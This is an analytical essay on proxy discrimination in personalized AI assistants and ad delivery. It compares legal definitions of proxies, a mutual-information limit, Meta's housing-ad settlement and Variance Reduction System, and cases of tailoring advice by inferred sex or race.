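If the algorithm marks down graduates of the women's college because it learned from an employer's past bias against women, the college is a statistical proxy for sex, since including it would not improve the predictions of a model that already included sex. The college probably also meets the historical definition, because women's colleges exist largely as a result of other colleges once refusing to admit women.

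Veteran status is a plausible historical proxy for sex, because the military's exclusion of women helps explain why most veterans are men. The veterans' preference doesn't use it as a statistical proxy, though, because a legislature that wants to reward military service gains nothing from the fact that most veterans are men.

### Hellman's argument about how to choose

People use the word "proxy" in all three ways, so Hellman thinks studying ordinary usage can't settle which definition is right. She proposes asking the more practical question of whether the law should treat a decision based on the input as if it were based on the attribute. In this sense, calling a postcode a proxy for race means a lender needs as strong a justification for using postcodes as for using race. It doesn't mean that using postcodes is always wrong.

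Whether using a proxy counts as discriminating by the protected attribute depends partly on what discrimination is. Hellman imagines a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a factor in hiring but unconsciously rates a Black candidate as less qualified because of his race. Jack has discriminated by race if that means race caused the worse treatment, but not if it means he acted on race as a reason he accepts.

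People who define discrimination by the decision-maker's reasons can accept only the intentional account of proxies, while those who define it by causes can accept any of the three accounts. US law contains both approaches, since the but-for test in *Bostock* concerns causes and *Feeney* concerns reasons.

The choice also depends on why the law protects the attribute. Hellman thinks treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. On this view, an input is a proxy if the attribute is among the causes of the outcome and using the input expresses something similar to using the attribute. She argues that excluding Wellesley graduates meets this standard because people know Wellesley as a women's college. Refusing loans by postcode plausibly meets it too, because the practice has a well-known racial history, though she finds this a closer case. Favoring applicants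 whose parents didn't go to college does not meet it, even if the university's purpose is racial diversity. Here she disagrees with the Attorney General's memorandum.

A different view of the law's purpose would change the results. Prince and Schwarcz list several aims of anti-discrimination laws, including reversing the effects of past discrimination and making sure people aren't deterred from socially valuable behavior. Someone who cares most about past discrimination would prefer the historical account. But if a law protects genetic information so that people feel free to take genetic tests and join support groups, an insurer that charges their members more defeats that purpose, whatever the history.

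Hellman doesn't defend her own answers to these questions in the paper, so her argument explains the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, also concludes that choosing a definition is a moral and political decision. It notes that courts have called geographic location and ancestry proxies for race but have declined to do so for certain hairstyles closely associated with race. It finds no formal property that explains the difference.

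### Capacity and use

Tschantz breaks the idea of a proxy into measurable parts. The two main ones are capacity, which is how accurately someone could recover the protected attribute from the input, and use, which is how far the model's output depends on the input. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues build a legal test on this distinction.

A test based on capacity alone would rule out almost any rich input. A photograph of a face reveals skin color, but as Weerts and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that every face recognition system uses skin color to someone's disadvantage. Similarly, banning inputs with capacity would effectively ban long chat histories. Tschantz also warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor tries so many measures and subgroups that almost any input eventually looks like a proxy.

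A test that requires both capacity and use can still flag harmless cases. Tschantz imagines software that predicts which exit a gym's customers will want to use, based on which locker room they used. The locker room reveals a customer's sex, but the software presumably relies on the locker room only because it is closer to one exit.

Weerts and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for both parts. Their test is for what EU law calls direct discrimination, which companies generally can't justify. The input must be "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, and it must significantly influence the outcome and leave the person worse off. In the classic example, *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision against a woman because of her pregnancy was direct sex discrimination.

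Courts haven't said exactly how close the link between a proxy and a protected attribute must be, though British courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected attribute. The swimming pool rule in *James v Eastleigh* met this standard because the only people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were men, even though men over 65 swam free.

The Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban could also affect someone who wears a large political badge. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues conclude from the cases that a statistical association isn't enough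 and that the attribute must in effect determine whether the criterion applies to someone.

Several inputs can meet this standard together when none does alone. If a boys' school started to admit girls in a certain year, having attended it doesn't reveal a person's sex, but having attended before that year does. It is still unknown how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

Under this test, marking down graduates of a women's college would be direct discrimination, because it disadvantages only women. Using postcodes probably wouldn't be direct race discrimination, because people of different races share them. The lender could still face a claim of indirect discrimination, but could try to justify the practice. Weerts and colleagues also warn developers that passing this test doesn't rule out direct discrimination, because EU law recognizes other kinds.

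### A numerical limit

Swisher wants lawmakers to add a numerical test based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

X is the protected attribute, Y is the model's decision, and the sum runs over every combination of their values. The result is zero if the decision reveals nothing about the attribute. With two equally large groups and two possible decisions, the maximum is one bit, reached when the decision reveals a person's group with certainty.

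Suppose a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between race and recommendation is about 0.278 bits. Swisher suggests a limit such as 0.1 bits, or 10% on a normalized scale. If a model exceeded the limit, the law would presume that it discriminates by proxy, and the plaintiff wouldn't need to identify the input responsible.

The test measures decisions, so a model doesn't fail merely because one of its inputs reveals a protected attribute. But the test also doesn't account for why decisions differ between groups. An assistant that recommended cervical screening to the users who need it could easily exceed the limit, because hardly any men would receive that advice.

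In other cases, 0.1 bits is a lenient limit. With two groups of equal size, a model could recommend 68% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants and stay below it. The Black applicants' rate would be less than half the white applicants' rate. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a rate below 80% of the highest group's is evidence of disparate impact.

The limit would also miss discrimination against applicants who attended a women's college. Suppose 10 of 500 female applicants attended one, and the model rejects all 10 for that reason but recommends half of the other women and half of 500 men. The mutual information would be less than 0.0001 bits, even though the model rejected 10 women based on a criterion that only women could meet.

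### Is a user vector a proxy?

A user vector, such as z in variational preference learning, is harder to classify as a proxy than a postcode or a college, because the encoder builds it from many of the user's choices, nobody selected it for its link to race or sex, and part of it reflects what the user likes.

In a simple case, the statistical account can separate these parts. In the invented population described earlier, women more often choose warm answers and lower salary figures. After Robin chose two warm answers, the model predicted a 39% chance that Robin would prefer the high figure. If the model also had Robin's sex as an input, and Robin were a woman, the prediction would be 38% whether she had chosen two warm answers or two blunt ones. Her choices of tone don't change the prediction once the model includes sex, so they are proxies for sex.

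A past choice about salary is different because it would change the prediction even in a model that included sex. If Robin had chosen the high figure once before, the prediction would rise from 38% to 58%. That part of the vector reflects her own taste. The whole vector is therefore a proxy under a definition that requires only some of its predictive power to come from sex, but not under one that requires all of it to.

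The definition of a proxy in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) covers quantities that a program computes on the way to its output. Such a quantity is a proxy if it is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. As Tschantz explains, the association has to work in both directions. In a gym with separate locker rooms for women and men, a program could infer a user's sex from their locker number, but not the number from their sex. The proxy is the locker room, which the program could work out from the number.

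Robin's vector is like the locker number, because it may reveal her sex along with much that her sex doesn't predict. The reward model might still compute a value from the vector that closely tracks sex and lowers the score of the high salary figure. That value would be a proxy for sex even if the whole vector was not. It may be hard to find in a real model, because a single number can combine a preference for warm answers with a preference for lower salary figures.

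Applying the historical account requires knowing where each pattern in the vector came from, and the vector doesn't contain that information. If women choose lower figures because employers have punished them for asking for more, past discrimination explains part of the pattern. Women's preference for warm answers might have another origin. Under this account, some parts of the vector could therefore be proxies while others are neutral.

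Johnson also allows that a model may explicitly represent the protected attribute, and then the discrimination is of the ordinary kind. But the invented population shows that no one can tell from a model's scores alone whether it represents sex.

Under the intentional account, the vector is not a proxy, because nobody chose it to disadvantage women. A developer who learned of the effect but kept the vector to improve accuracy would probably be acting "in spite of" it.

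Hellman doesn't discuss user vectors, but her definition has the awkward consequence that it could cover a written persona and not a vector that produces the same salary figure. Sex can be a cause of the score, which satisfies the first half of the definition. The second half is harder to meet, because an unlabeled list of numbers has no public meaning comparable to Wellesley's. A written persona that described Robin as "a woman" would have such a meaning. Hellman could reply that giving women lower figures is demeaning however the model arrives at them, but she would then be judging the outcome rather than the input.

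The vector would probably also fail the test for an inextricable link. In the invented population, one in 17 users who choose two warm answers is a man, and these men would receive the lower figure too. A longer history could predict sex more accurately, but a man could still have made the same choices. In Europe, Robin would therefore more likely have a claim of indirect discrimination.

Swisher's limit applies to the advice, so whether a policy meets it depends on how strongly training amplifies the scores. Suppose half the users are women and half are men, every man has Alex's margin for the high figure, and every woman has Robin's. A policy trained with η = 1 gives the high figure to 57% of men and 45% of women, which comes to about 0.01 bits and is well within the limit. With η = 10, the rates are 95% and 12%, or about 0.6 bits, which exceeds the limit even though the reward model and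 user vectors are the same.

If a regulator applied the limit to the vector instead, the limit would test only capacity. A vector would exceed 0.1 bits if a classifier could use it to correctly identify the sex of 69% of women and 69% of men. Many user vectors would probably fail, even if no score depended on what they revealed.

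## Personalized advertising as a legal precedent

Courts and regulators have dealt with personalized adverts for longer than with personalized answers. On Facebook, a learned score helps decide which users see an advert for a flat, a job or a college. The score can separate people by sex or race even if the advertiser mentions neither. Facebook's owner, Meta, has faced claims over this in American courts and before equality bodies in Europe.

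### How an advert reaches a user

An advert passes through two stages. In targeting, the advertiser and the platform define an audience. In delivery, the platform alone decides who in that audience sees the advert. Each time there is room for one in a user's feed, Meta runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

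total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user.

Suppose a job advert and a shoe advert compete for a place in Alex's feed and in Robin's. Both have a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1. The system predicts that Alex will click on the job advert 3% of the time and Robin 2%, and that each will click on the shoe advert 2.5% of the time. The job advert is worth 0.40 for Alex and 0.30 for Robin, against 0.35 for the shoe advert. Alex therefore sees the job advert and Robin sees the shoe advert because of a small difference in predictions, as can happen in best-of-two selection.

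| | Advert delivery | Personalized reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Options scored | adverts competing for one place | draft answers to one question |
| Prediction | whether the user will act on the advert | which answer the user would prefer |
| Information about the user | profile, activity, device, friends | past choices, chats, a persona or a vector |
| Use of the score | the highest total value wins | the highest score wins, or the scores train the policy |

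If women clicked on a kind of job advert less often than men, the system can predict fewer clicks from anyone who behaves like those women. In a statement that the campaign group Global Witness published with its British complaint, Facebook said in its defense that the system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". A developer could defend Robin's lower salary figure in the same way.

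### The federal housing case

The first lawsuits mainly concerned targeting. In March 2019, Facebook settled several suits over housing, credit and employment adverts by promising major changes to its rules for advertisers (Eidelson and Frier, 2019, *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in ‘Historic’ Legal Accord*). Advertisers in these areas could no longer target people by age, gender, ZIP code or "ethnic affinity".

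Those limits didn't cover ad delivery. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought its own charge against Facebook. In a passage quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, HUD argued that by grouping users, the company's system could "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so HUD referred it to the Justice Department.

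The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It challenged Meta's ad targeting options, its ad delivery algorithm, and a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The department alleged disparate treatment on the grounds that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. It also alleged disparate impact on the grounds that the algorithms affected users differently depending on their group.

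No court ruled on either theory, because the parties announced a settlement on the day the Justice Department sued. A judge approved it six days later. Meta paid the Act's maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using the similar-users tool for housing adverts, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. The department later announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026.

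The case therefore shows what a regulator could obtain in a settlement but doesn't establish that a learned score can amount to disparate treatment.

### The Variance Reduction System

Meta's answer to the settlement was the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares two sets of proportions for each housing advert. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the adverts recently shown to people in the target audience. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advert, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

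variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over women and men, or over Black, Hispanic, white and other users. If women make up 50% of the eligible impressions but 60% of the advert's actual impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the advert's impressions from women to men to remove it.

Users report their own gender. Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It assigns a user to a group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

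When the proportions diverge, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid for some users. In the example above, raising the job advert's bid for Robin from 10 to 13 would raise its value from 0.30 to 0.36, enough to beat the shoe advert. The software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the latest variance figures and an embedding that summarizes the user, but not the user's race or gender. It can shift impressions from one group to another only if the embedding contains some information about group membership, so the correction appears to depend on the same kind of information as the original skew.

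The settlement doesn't require every advert to meet the limit. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, the targets are:

| Variance no higher than | Share of adverts, by gender | Share of adverts, by estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case. Meta proposed the reviewer, pays it and supplies the aggregated data. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse can recalculate the percentages but can do little to check the counts used to calculate them.

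### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advert twice, once labeled as housing, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. To avoid breaking the rules for real housing adverts, they used six adverts for other things: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white women and men. The researchers used three audiences for each advert and tested race and gender separately, which made 36 pairs.

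VRS met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with VRS. This method is partly circular, because adverts with VRS will tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimated ratio of 42%, because about 43% of the users whom Meta matched to the uploaded lists were Black.

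On average, turning VRS on cut the number of different people who saw an advert by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six tests of the hair-product advert, both of the groups compared saw it less often, so the system had narrowed the gap partly by showing the advert less to the group that had been seeing it more.

Other designs may avoid this. The researchers ran separate campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and split the $20 equally among the campaigns. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did. However, this design openly sorts people by race and sex, which could create its own legal problem.

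Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets, but the effect there looks much weaker. When the researchers labeled the hair-product advert as housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit advert, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without VRS. This test used only one advert, but its variance stayed above 10% under both the job and credit labels.

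The settlement's own terms cause some of the problems. They measure variance in impressions, so Meta could show an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman with zero variance by gender. They also count every advert equally, however many people see it. Using about 33,000 political adverts as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the 19% of adverts with the most impressions, which accounted for 78.9% of the total. They showed that the terms allow this, but not that Meta does it.

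### Private and local lawsuits

Private plaintiffs have had to overcome Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, users alleged that the company's targeting tools had violated housing discrimination laws by keeping housing adverts from them. The Ninth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal of the suit, allowing it to proceed. It didn't decide whether Facebook had discriminated, and its decision isn't binding precedent.

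In *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, Samantha Liapes alleged that Facebook had denied women and older people equal access to insurance adverts. She sued under California's Unruh Act, which usually requires intentional discrimination. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*, the trial court thought Facebook's advertising tools were neutral and at most had a disparate impact. The state's Court of Appeal reinstated the suit in September 2023, reasoning that "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender" (quoted in Egelko, 2023, *‘Watershed decision’ says Facebook can be sued for steering ads away*).

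California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm representing Liapes. She still has to prove her allegations. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, the legal scholar Goldman objects that the court treated choosing an advert's audience, a form of publishing, like selling goods in a shop. He also notes that insurers routinely charge different prices for life insurance by age and gender.

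Liapes's case involved explicit age and gender categories, whereas inferred race is central to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, which a civil rights group filed in Washington, D.C., in February 2025. The group alleges in its *Complaint* (2025) that Meta steers for-profit college adverts towards Black users and public college adverts towards white users. Brookings describes an earlier Princeton study that found this pattern.

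In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* allows a disparate impact claim under the city's Human Rights Act because the group had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a disparity. On Section 230, the judge reasoned that the alleged harm came from Meta's steering and not from the content of the colleges' adverts. At this stage, a court must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that Meta discriminated. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

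Washington, D.C.'s law fits chatbots better than most federal statutes do. It covers services to people in the city even if the provider has no premises there and charges nothing. It also forbids discrimination by "actual or perceived" race, so a user could complain even if the system inferred their race wrongly. The Equal Rights Center also claims that Meta misled Black users by telling them it selected adverts for relevance when it was also selecting them by race. A company that promised advice fitted to each person's needs could face a similar claim if its reward model relied on inferred race.

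### European decisions on job adverts

The European complaints arose from tests by Global Witness in which Facebook chose who saw job adverts. In one example cited by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, women received 97% of the impressions of an advert for a receptionist, and men received 96% of those for a mechanic.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. According to Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to stop it from reinforcing stereotypes. Under that reasoning, not knowing about a disparity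 is a weak defense for a developer who never tests a reward model.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended measures to make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to NDTV. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

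The French regulator found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It classified this as indirect discrimination, as the Dutch institute had, though the wording sounds like direct discrimination. The classification matters because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination. Both bodies went further than the American courts, which have allowed claims to proceed without deciding them, but neither can impose its conclusions on Meta as a court could.

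### Where the comparison fails

Adverts allocate opportunities, since people who never see a job can't apply for it. A career assistant answers every user, and its answers may differ only in tone or emphasis. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) counts who received the same advert, but counting can't show whether a blunt answer is worse than a warm one.

Salary figures are easier to count. Suppose half the people asking are women, every man has Alex's margin, and every woman has Robin's. If the assistant recommended the high figure as often to women as to men, women would receive half of those recommendations. A policy trained with η = 1 gives them 44%, a variance of about 6%, which would be within the settlement's 10% limit. At η = 10, they receive 11%, a variance of about 39%.

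Even this calculation assumes that everyone asks the same question. An advertiser defines one audience for each advert, and VRS uses that audience as its baseline. An assistant's users choose their own questions, and women and men may ask about different jobs or describe their experience differently. Users may also have asked for a certain kind of advice, whereas people on Facebook don't request the adverts they see.

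Personalized advertising also involves a trade-off between people that doesn't apply here. Adverts compete for limited space and advertisers have limited budgets, so showing an advert to Robin may mean that someone else misses it, whereas recommending the high figure to Robin takes nothing from Alex.

An assistant most closely resembles personalized advertising when it chooses which job vacancies or flats to mention. A user can question a salary figure the assistant gives, but can't question the omission of a vacancy they don't know about.

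## When tailoring becomes unequal treatment

An auditor can count how often women and men receive the high salary figure, but the count doesn't show whether the difference is wrong. The case against the career assistant needs five premises:

1. Alex and Robin are in the same position as far as the task is concerned.
2. The assistant answers them differently.
3. It does so because of the group it infers for each of them.
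4. The difference leaves Robin worse off.
5. Nothing about the task warrants the difference.

Hellman quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who defines discriminating against someone as treating her worse than others "because she has or is believed to have some particular feature" that they lack. The words "believed to have" extend the definition to a man who is treated worse because a model misclassifies him as a woman. But a minimum driving age of 16 also discriminates by age in this descriptive sense, as Hellman notes, and is clearly permissible. An argument that tailoring is wrong therefore also needs premises about the users' position and the task.

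### Testing the premises

Alex and Robin have the same occupation, qualifications and experience, but they may want different things. A waiter who brings tea to one customer and coffee to another isn't treating them unequally if that is what they like. How far preferences justify different answers depends on the request. A user's taste largely determines which bedtime story is good. But the right salary to request depends mainly on what employers will pay, and a user's fondness for modest advice doesn't change that.

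Attitudes to risk are a harder case. Suppose a request for $75,000 leads to a job 80% of the time, a request for $62,000 leads to one 95% of the time, and an applicant who fails gets nothing. The higher request is worth slightly more on average, $60,000 against $58,900, but someone who can't afford a month without pay might sensibly make the lower one. Robin's finances could justify a lower figure. But the assistant could ask about them, and women's average caution is poor evidence of what Robin can afford.

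Preferences can also result from unfair treatment. If women ask for less pay because employers have penalized women who asked for more, an assistant that defers to their caution prolongs the effect of those penalties, but overriding that caution is paternalistic. The assistant can avoid both problems by giving every user both the lower and the higher figure and explaining the risk of asking for more.

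Whether the answers differ is a factual question, but a policy's answers vary at random, so one pair isn't enough to answer it. Answering it requires comparing how likely each user is to get each answer.

The developer's best reply is that the model learned from Robin's own choices, and that a man with the same history would get the same figure. This is convincing if Robin has compared salary advice before and kept choosing the lower figure. It is much weaker if Robin has only chosen warm answers over blunt ones. In the invented population described earlier, those choices gave Robin almost the same prediction as the average woman.

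The reply fails if similar users' scores outweigh Robin's own, as they can in Zhang and colleagues' reward model, P-GenRM, because the lower figure is then not Robin's choice. It might not reflect Robin's sex either, since people can be similar in many other ways. An auditor would have to find out who the similar users were.

The philosopher Lily Hu questions the distinction between a group and the patterns that go with it. On her view, as Hellman describes it, some of the traits that machine learning finds to be correlated with being Black are part of what it means, socially, to be Black. A model that responds to those traits is responding to race, even if it has no label for race. If the same is true of sex, a preference for warm answers might be part of what it means to be a woman. Taken far enough, this view would make most personalization group-based. Hellman avoids the dispute by pointing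 out that whether a pattern is a proxy for the group or part of it makes no practical difference if the law treats a proxy like the attribute itself.

Whether tailoring causes harm is also open to dispute. Suppose an assistant explains compound interest to one user with a football example and to another with a gardening example. If both explanations are equally clear, neither user has lost anything, even if the assistant chose the examples by sex. US employment law also requires some harm, though *Muldrow* set a low threshold.

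But two answers can earn the same rating and still differ in value to the user. Both salary drafts are polite, accurate and within the usual range. The largest average gap that Kearney and colleagues found was roughly $400. If Robin's draft leads to starting pay that much lower, and pay rises by 3% a year, Robin loses about $4,600 over ten years.

Differences in tone are harder to assess. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy, aimed at people of a given sex and age. The models tended to write more assertively for men and young people, and more warmly for women and older people.

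Islam also gave each message a persuasion score. The score rises when verbs that portray someone as in control outnumber weaker ones, and when words such as "will" and "must" outnumber "might" and "could". Each command adds a tenth of a point. Messages for men scored higher, and the gaps widened when the prompt also specified a theme and a region. The score measures wording, not its effect on readers, so it doesn't establish that women received worse messages. The prompts named the group and asked for a targeted message, so the study doesn't show how models behave when they have only inferred the group.

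Finally, the task may warrant a difference. A person's sex is relevant to some medical questions, for example, but that doesn't mean a guess about it is good enough. Let p be the probability that the guess is right, c the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and k the cost of asking the user. Asking is better on average when:

(1 − p) × c > k

In the invented population, two warm choices made it 94% likely that Robin was a woman. If the assistant gave medical advice on that basis, one in 17 users who made the same choices would get advice meant for the other sex. A short question about the user's sex would usually prevent this.

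### Six cases

An assistant might explain a loan agreement in simpler words to a user it infers is old. This becomes unequal treatment if the user loses something by it. Plain wording that still mentions the penalty for early repayment helps most readers, but a version that omits the penalty leaves an older customer less informed than a younger one. Signs of confusion in the user's messages would be a better reason to simplify than age. US credit law covers age, so it could apply to a bank's assistant but not to most general chatbots, though a user who finds the wording patronizing has the same moral complaint against either.

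In the salary case, the reason for the lower figure determines whether the tailoring is unequal treatment, because the users are equally qualified and the lower figure could cost Robin money. If Robin asked for cautious advice, the assistant is following a request, but if it lowered the figure because of Robin's inferred sex, all five premises hold. Title VII would cover an employer's tool that did this but probably not Robin's own assistant. The assistant's conduct may be morally worse than the employer's tool's, because Robin relies on the assistant for help.

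Medical advice should differ between users when the task warrants it. Cervical screening, for example, is useless to most men, but recommending it to nobody would be dangerous. The recommendation should depend on whether someone has a cervix, which some transgender men do, so even a correct inference about gender can lead to the wrong advice. Legal and ethical standards mostly support giving different advice, but they can conflict over how the assistant obtained the information. In the EU, an assistant that infers a pregnancy from old chats may be processing health data unlawfully, even if its advice is good.

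Suppose two users ask whether a carbon tax reduces emissions, and the assistant infers that one is conservative and the other progressive. It could fairly discuss costs first with one and climate benefits first with the other, if both ended up with the same accurate understanding. But their politics don't change the evidence, so the assistant would misinform both if it left out whatever each would dislike.

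The two users may be equally misinformed. Neither is then worse off than the other, so they can't complain about inequality, though both can object to being misled. Federal anti-discrimination statutes don't cover political opinion, so they don't help either user.

In the housing case, two home-seekers with the same budget ask where to look. The assistant suggests mostly Black neighborhoods to the one it takes to be Black and mostly white neighborhoods to the other. The two users are in the same position unless they have expressed a wish to live near people like themselves, for instance by asking to live near a particular church. A developer's claim that people generally prefer this would not change that. If neither user expressed such a wish, each loses the chance to consider areas the assistant left out.

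The Fair Housing Act forbids real estate agents to steer buyers by race, even if the neighborhoods are equally pleasant. Steering also harms people other than the buyer because it maintains segregation. In *Trafficante* (1972), the Supreme Court let tenants sue their landlord over the lost benefits of living in an integrated community. Judging the ethics of steering only by whether the buyer is worse off would miss that harm. It is unsettled how far the rules on steering apply to a chatbot that isn't acting for a seller or landlord.

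The last user says that she is a Black woman and asks how to negotiate her salary as one. Her request is now the cause of the tailoring, so the third premise fails. A useful answer might explain how employers tend to react when women negotiate, which an assistant that ignored sex would leave out. But her request doesn't justify suggesting a lower salary, and it doesn't cover later questions on other subjects. Someone who only mentions being a 60-year-old nurse hasn't asked for tailoring. Consent matters less legally than ethically here. US workers can't waive their Title VII rights in advance, so an employer using such a tool couldn't cite an applicant's request as a reason to pay her less.

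### User choice

A developer might defend tailoring by pointing out that users choose it. They turn on the memory feature and pick the answers the model learns from. The ChatGPT users interviewed by Monteiro and colleagues were mostly comfortable with inferences that improved their conversations.

But Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between memory, which holds facts a user has provided, and inference, which draws new conclusions from them. A user can agree to the first without agreeing to the second. They also cite research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text. Robin may have happily let the assistant remember old chats without expecting them to affect a salary figure.

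Choosing between two answers is even weaker consent. It shows which one Robin preferred at the time, but Robin might have chosen differently after learning that Alex was told to ask for more. Choice is a good defense of tailoring when the user knows what the system inferred and how it changes the answer, and can easily refuse.

### Accuracy

Another defense is that group membership helps the model predict what people want. Ryan and colleagues tested this on PRISM, whose participants had reported their demographics. Llama models of three sizes predicted which of two answers a user had preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

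| Information about the user | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Best version of SynthesizeMe | 52.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

With the largest judge, the best version of SynthesizeMe used selected past choices without a written persona. It beat giving the judge demographics by 3.87 percentage points, and demographics worked no better than no information about the user. A persona alone reached only 53.8%, so the useful information was in the past choices.

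The smallest judge gave the opposite result, with demographics ahead by 2.7 points. A weak model may be unable to learn much from a person's history and so do better with a crude label. Accuracy is therefore a poor reason to give a capable model demographic data, at least when it has some of the person's history, which it won't have for a new user.

Predictions based on a person's past choices may still depend on group, since those choices can reveal the person's sex. Personalization also improved accuracy only modestly compared with ordinary training. The largest reward model fine-tuned on many users' choices, with no information about the individual, was right 63.5% of the time. All these figures are lower than they would be on easier comparisons, because the test set consisted of comparisons on which AI judges disagreed.

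Even a perfect prediction of what Robin likes to read wouldn't answer the question Robin asked.

### Benefit to the group

Tailoring might also be fair if every group gains from it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this idea into a test with two conditions, taken from earlier work by Ustun and colleagues. Let R_g(h) be the average error that group g experiences under model h. The test compares a personalized model with a generic model, h₀, trained without the group attributes:

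R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0

Here h_g is the personalized model given the group's true label, and h_g′ is the same model given another group's label. The first condition, rationality, requires that no group do worse than under the generic model. The second, envy-freeness, requires that no group do better by claiming to be another.

Many developers assume that adding information can only help. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen for sleep apnea, with and without patients' age and sex:

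| Group | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell, but error rose for men under 30 and women over 60. These are errors on the training data, and similar effects appeared in new patients.

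One reason personalization can make predictions worse for a group is that training minimizes total error and a simple model can't represent every combination of traits. In the researchers' example of 101 invented patients, a condition is present in all 25 young men and all 25 old women, and absent in all 24 young women and all 27 old men. A generic model that predicts "absent" for everyone makes 50 errors. The best simple model with separate adjustments for age and sex makes only 24 errors, but all 24 are on young women, whom the generic model always classified correctly.

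The standard method significantly increased the error rate for at least one group on four of six clinical datasets. In a separate model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex raised the error for Black men by 2.7 percentage points. A hospital might include race in such a model because it expects Black patients to benefit.

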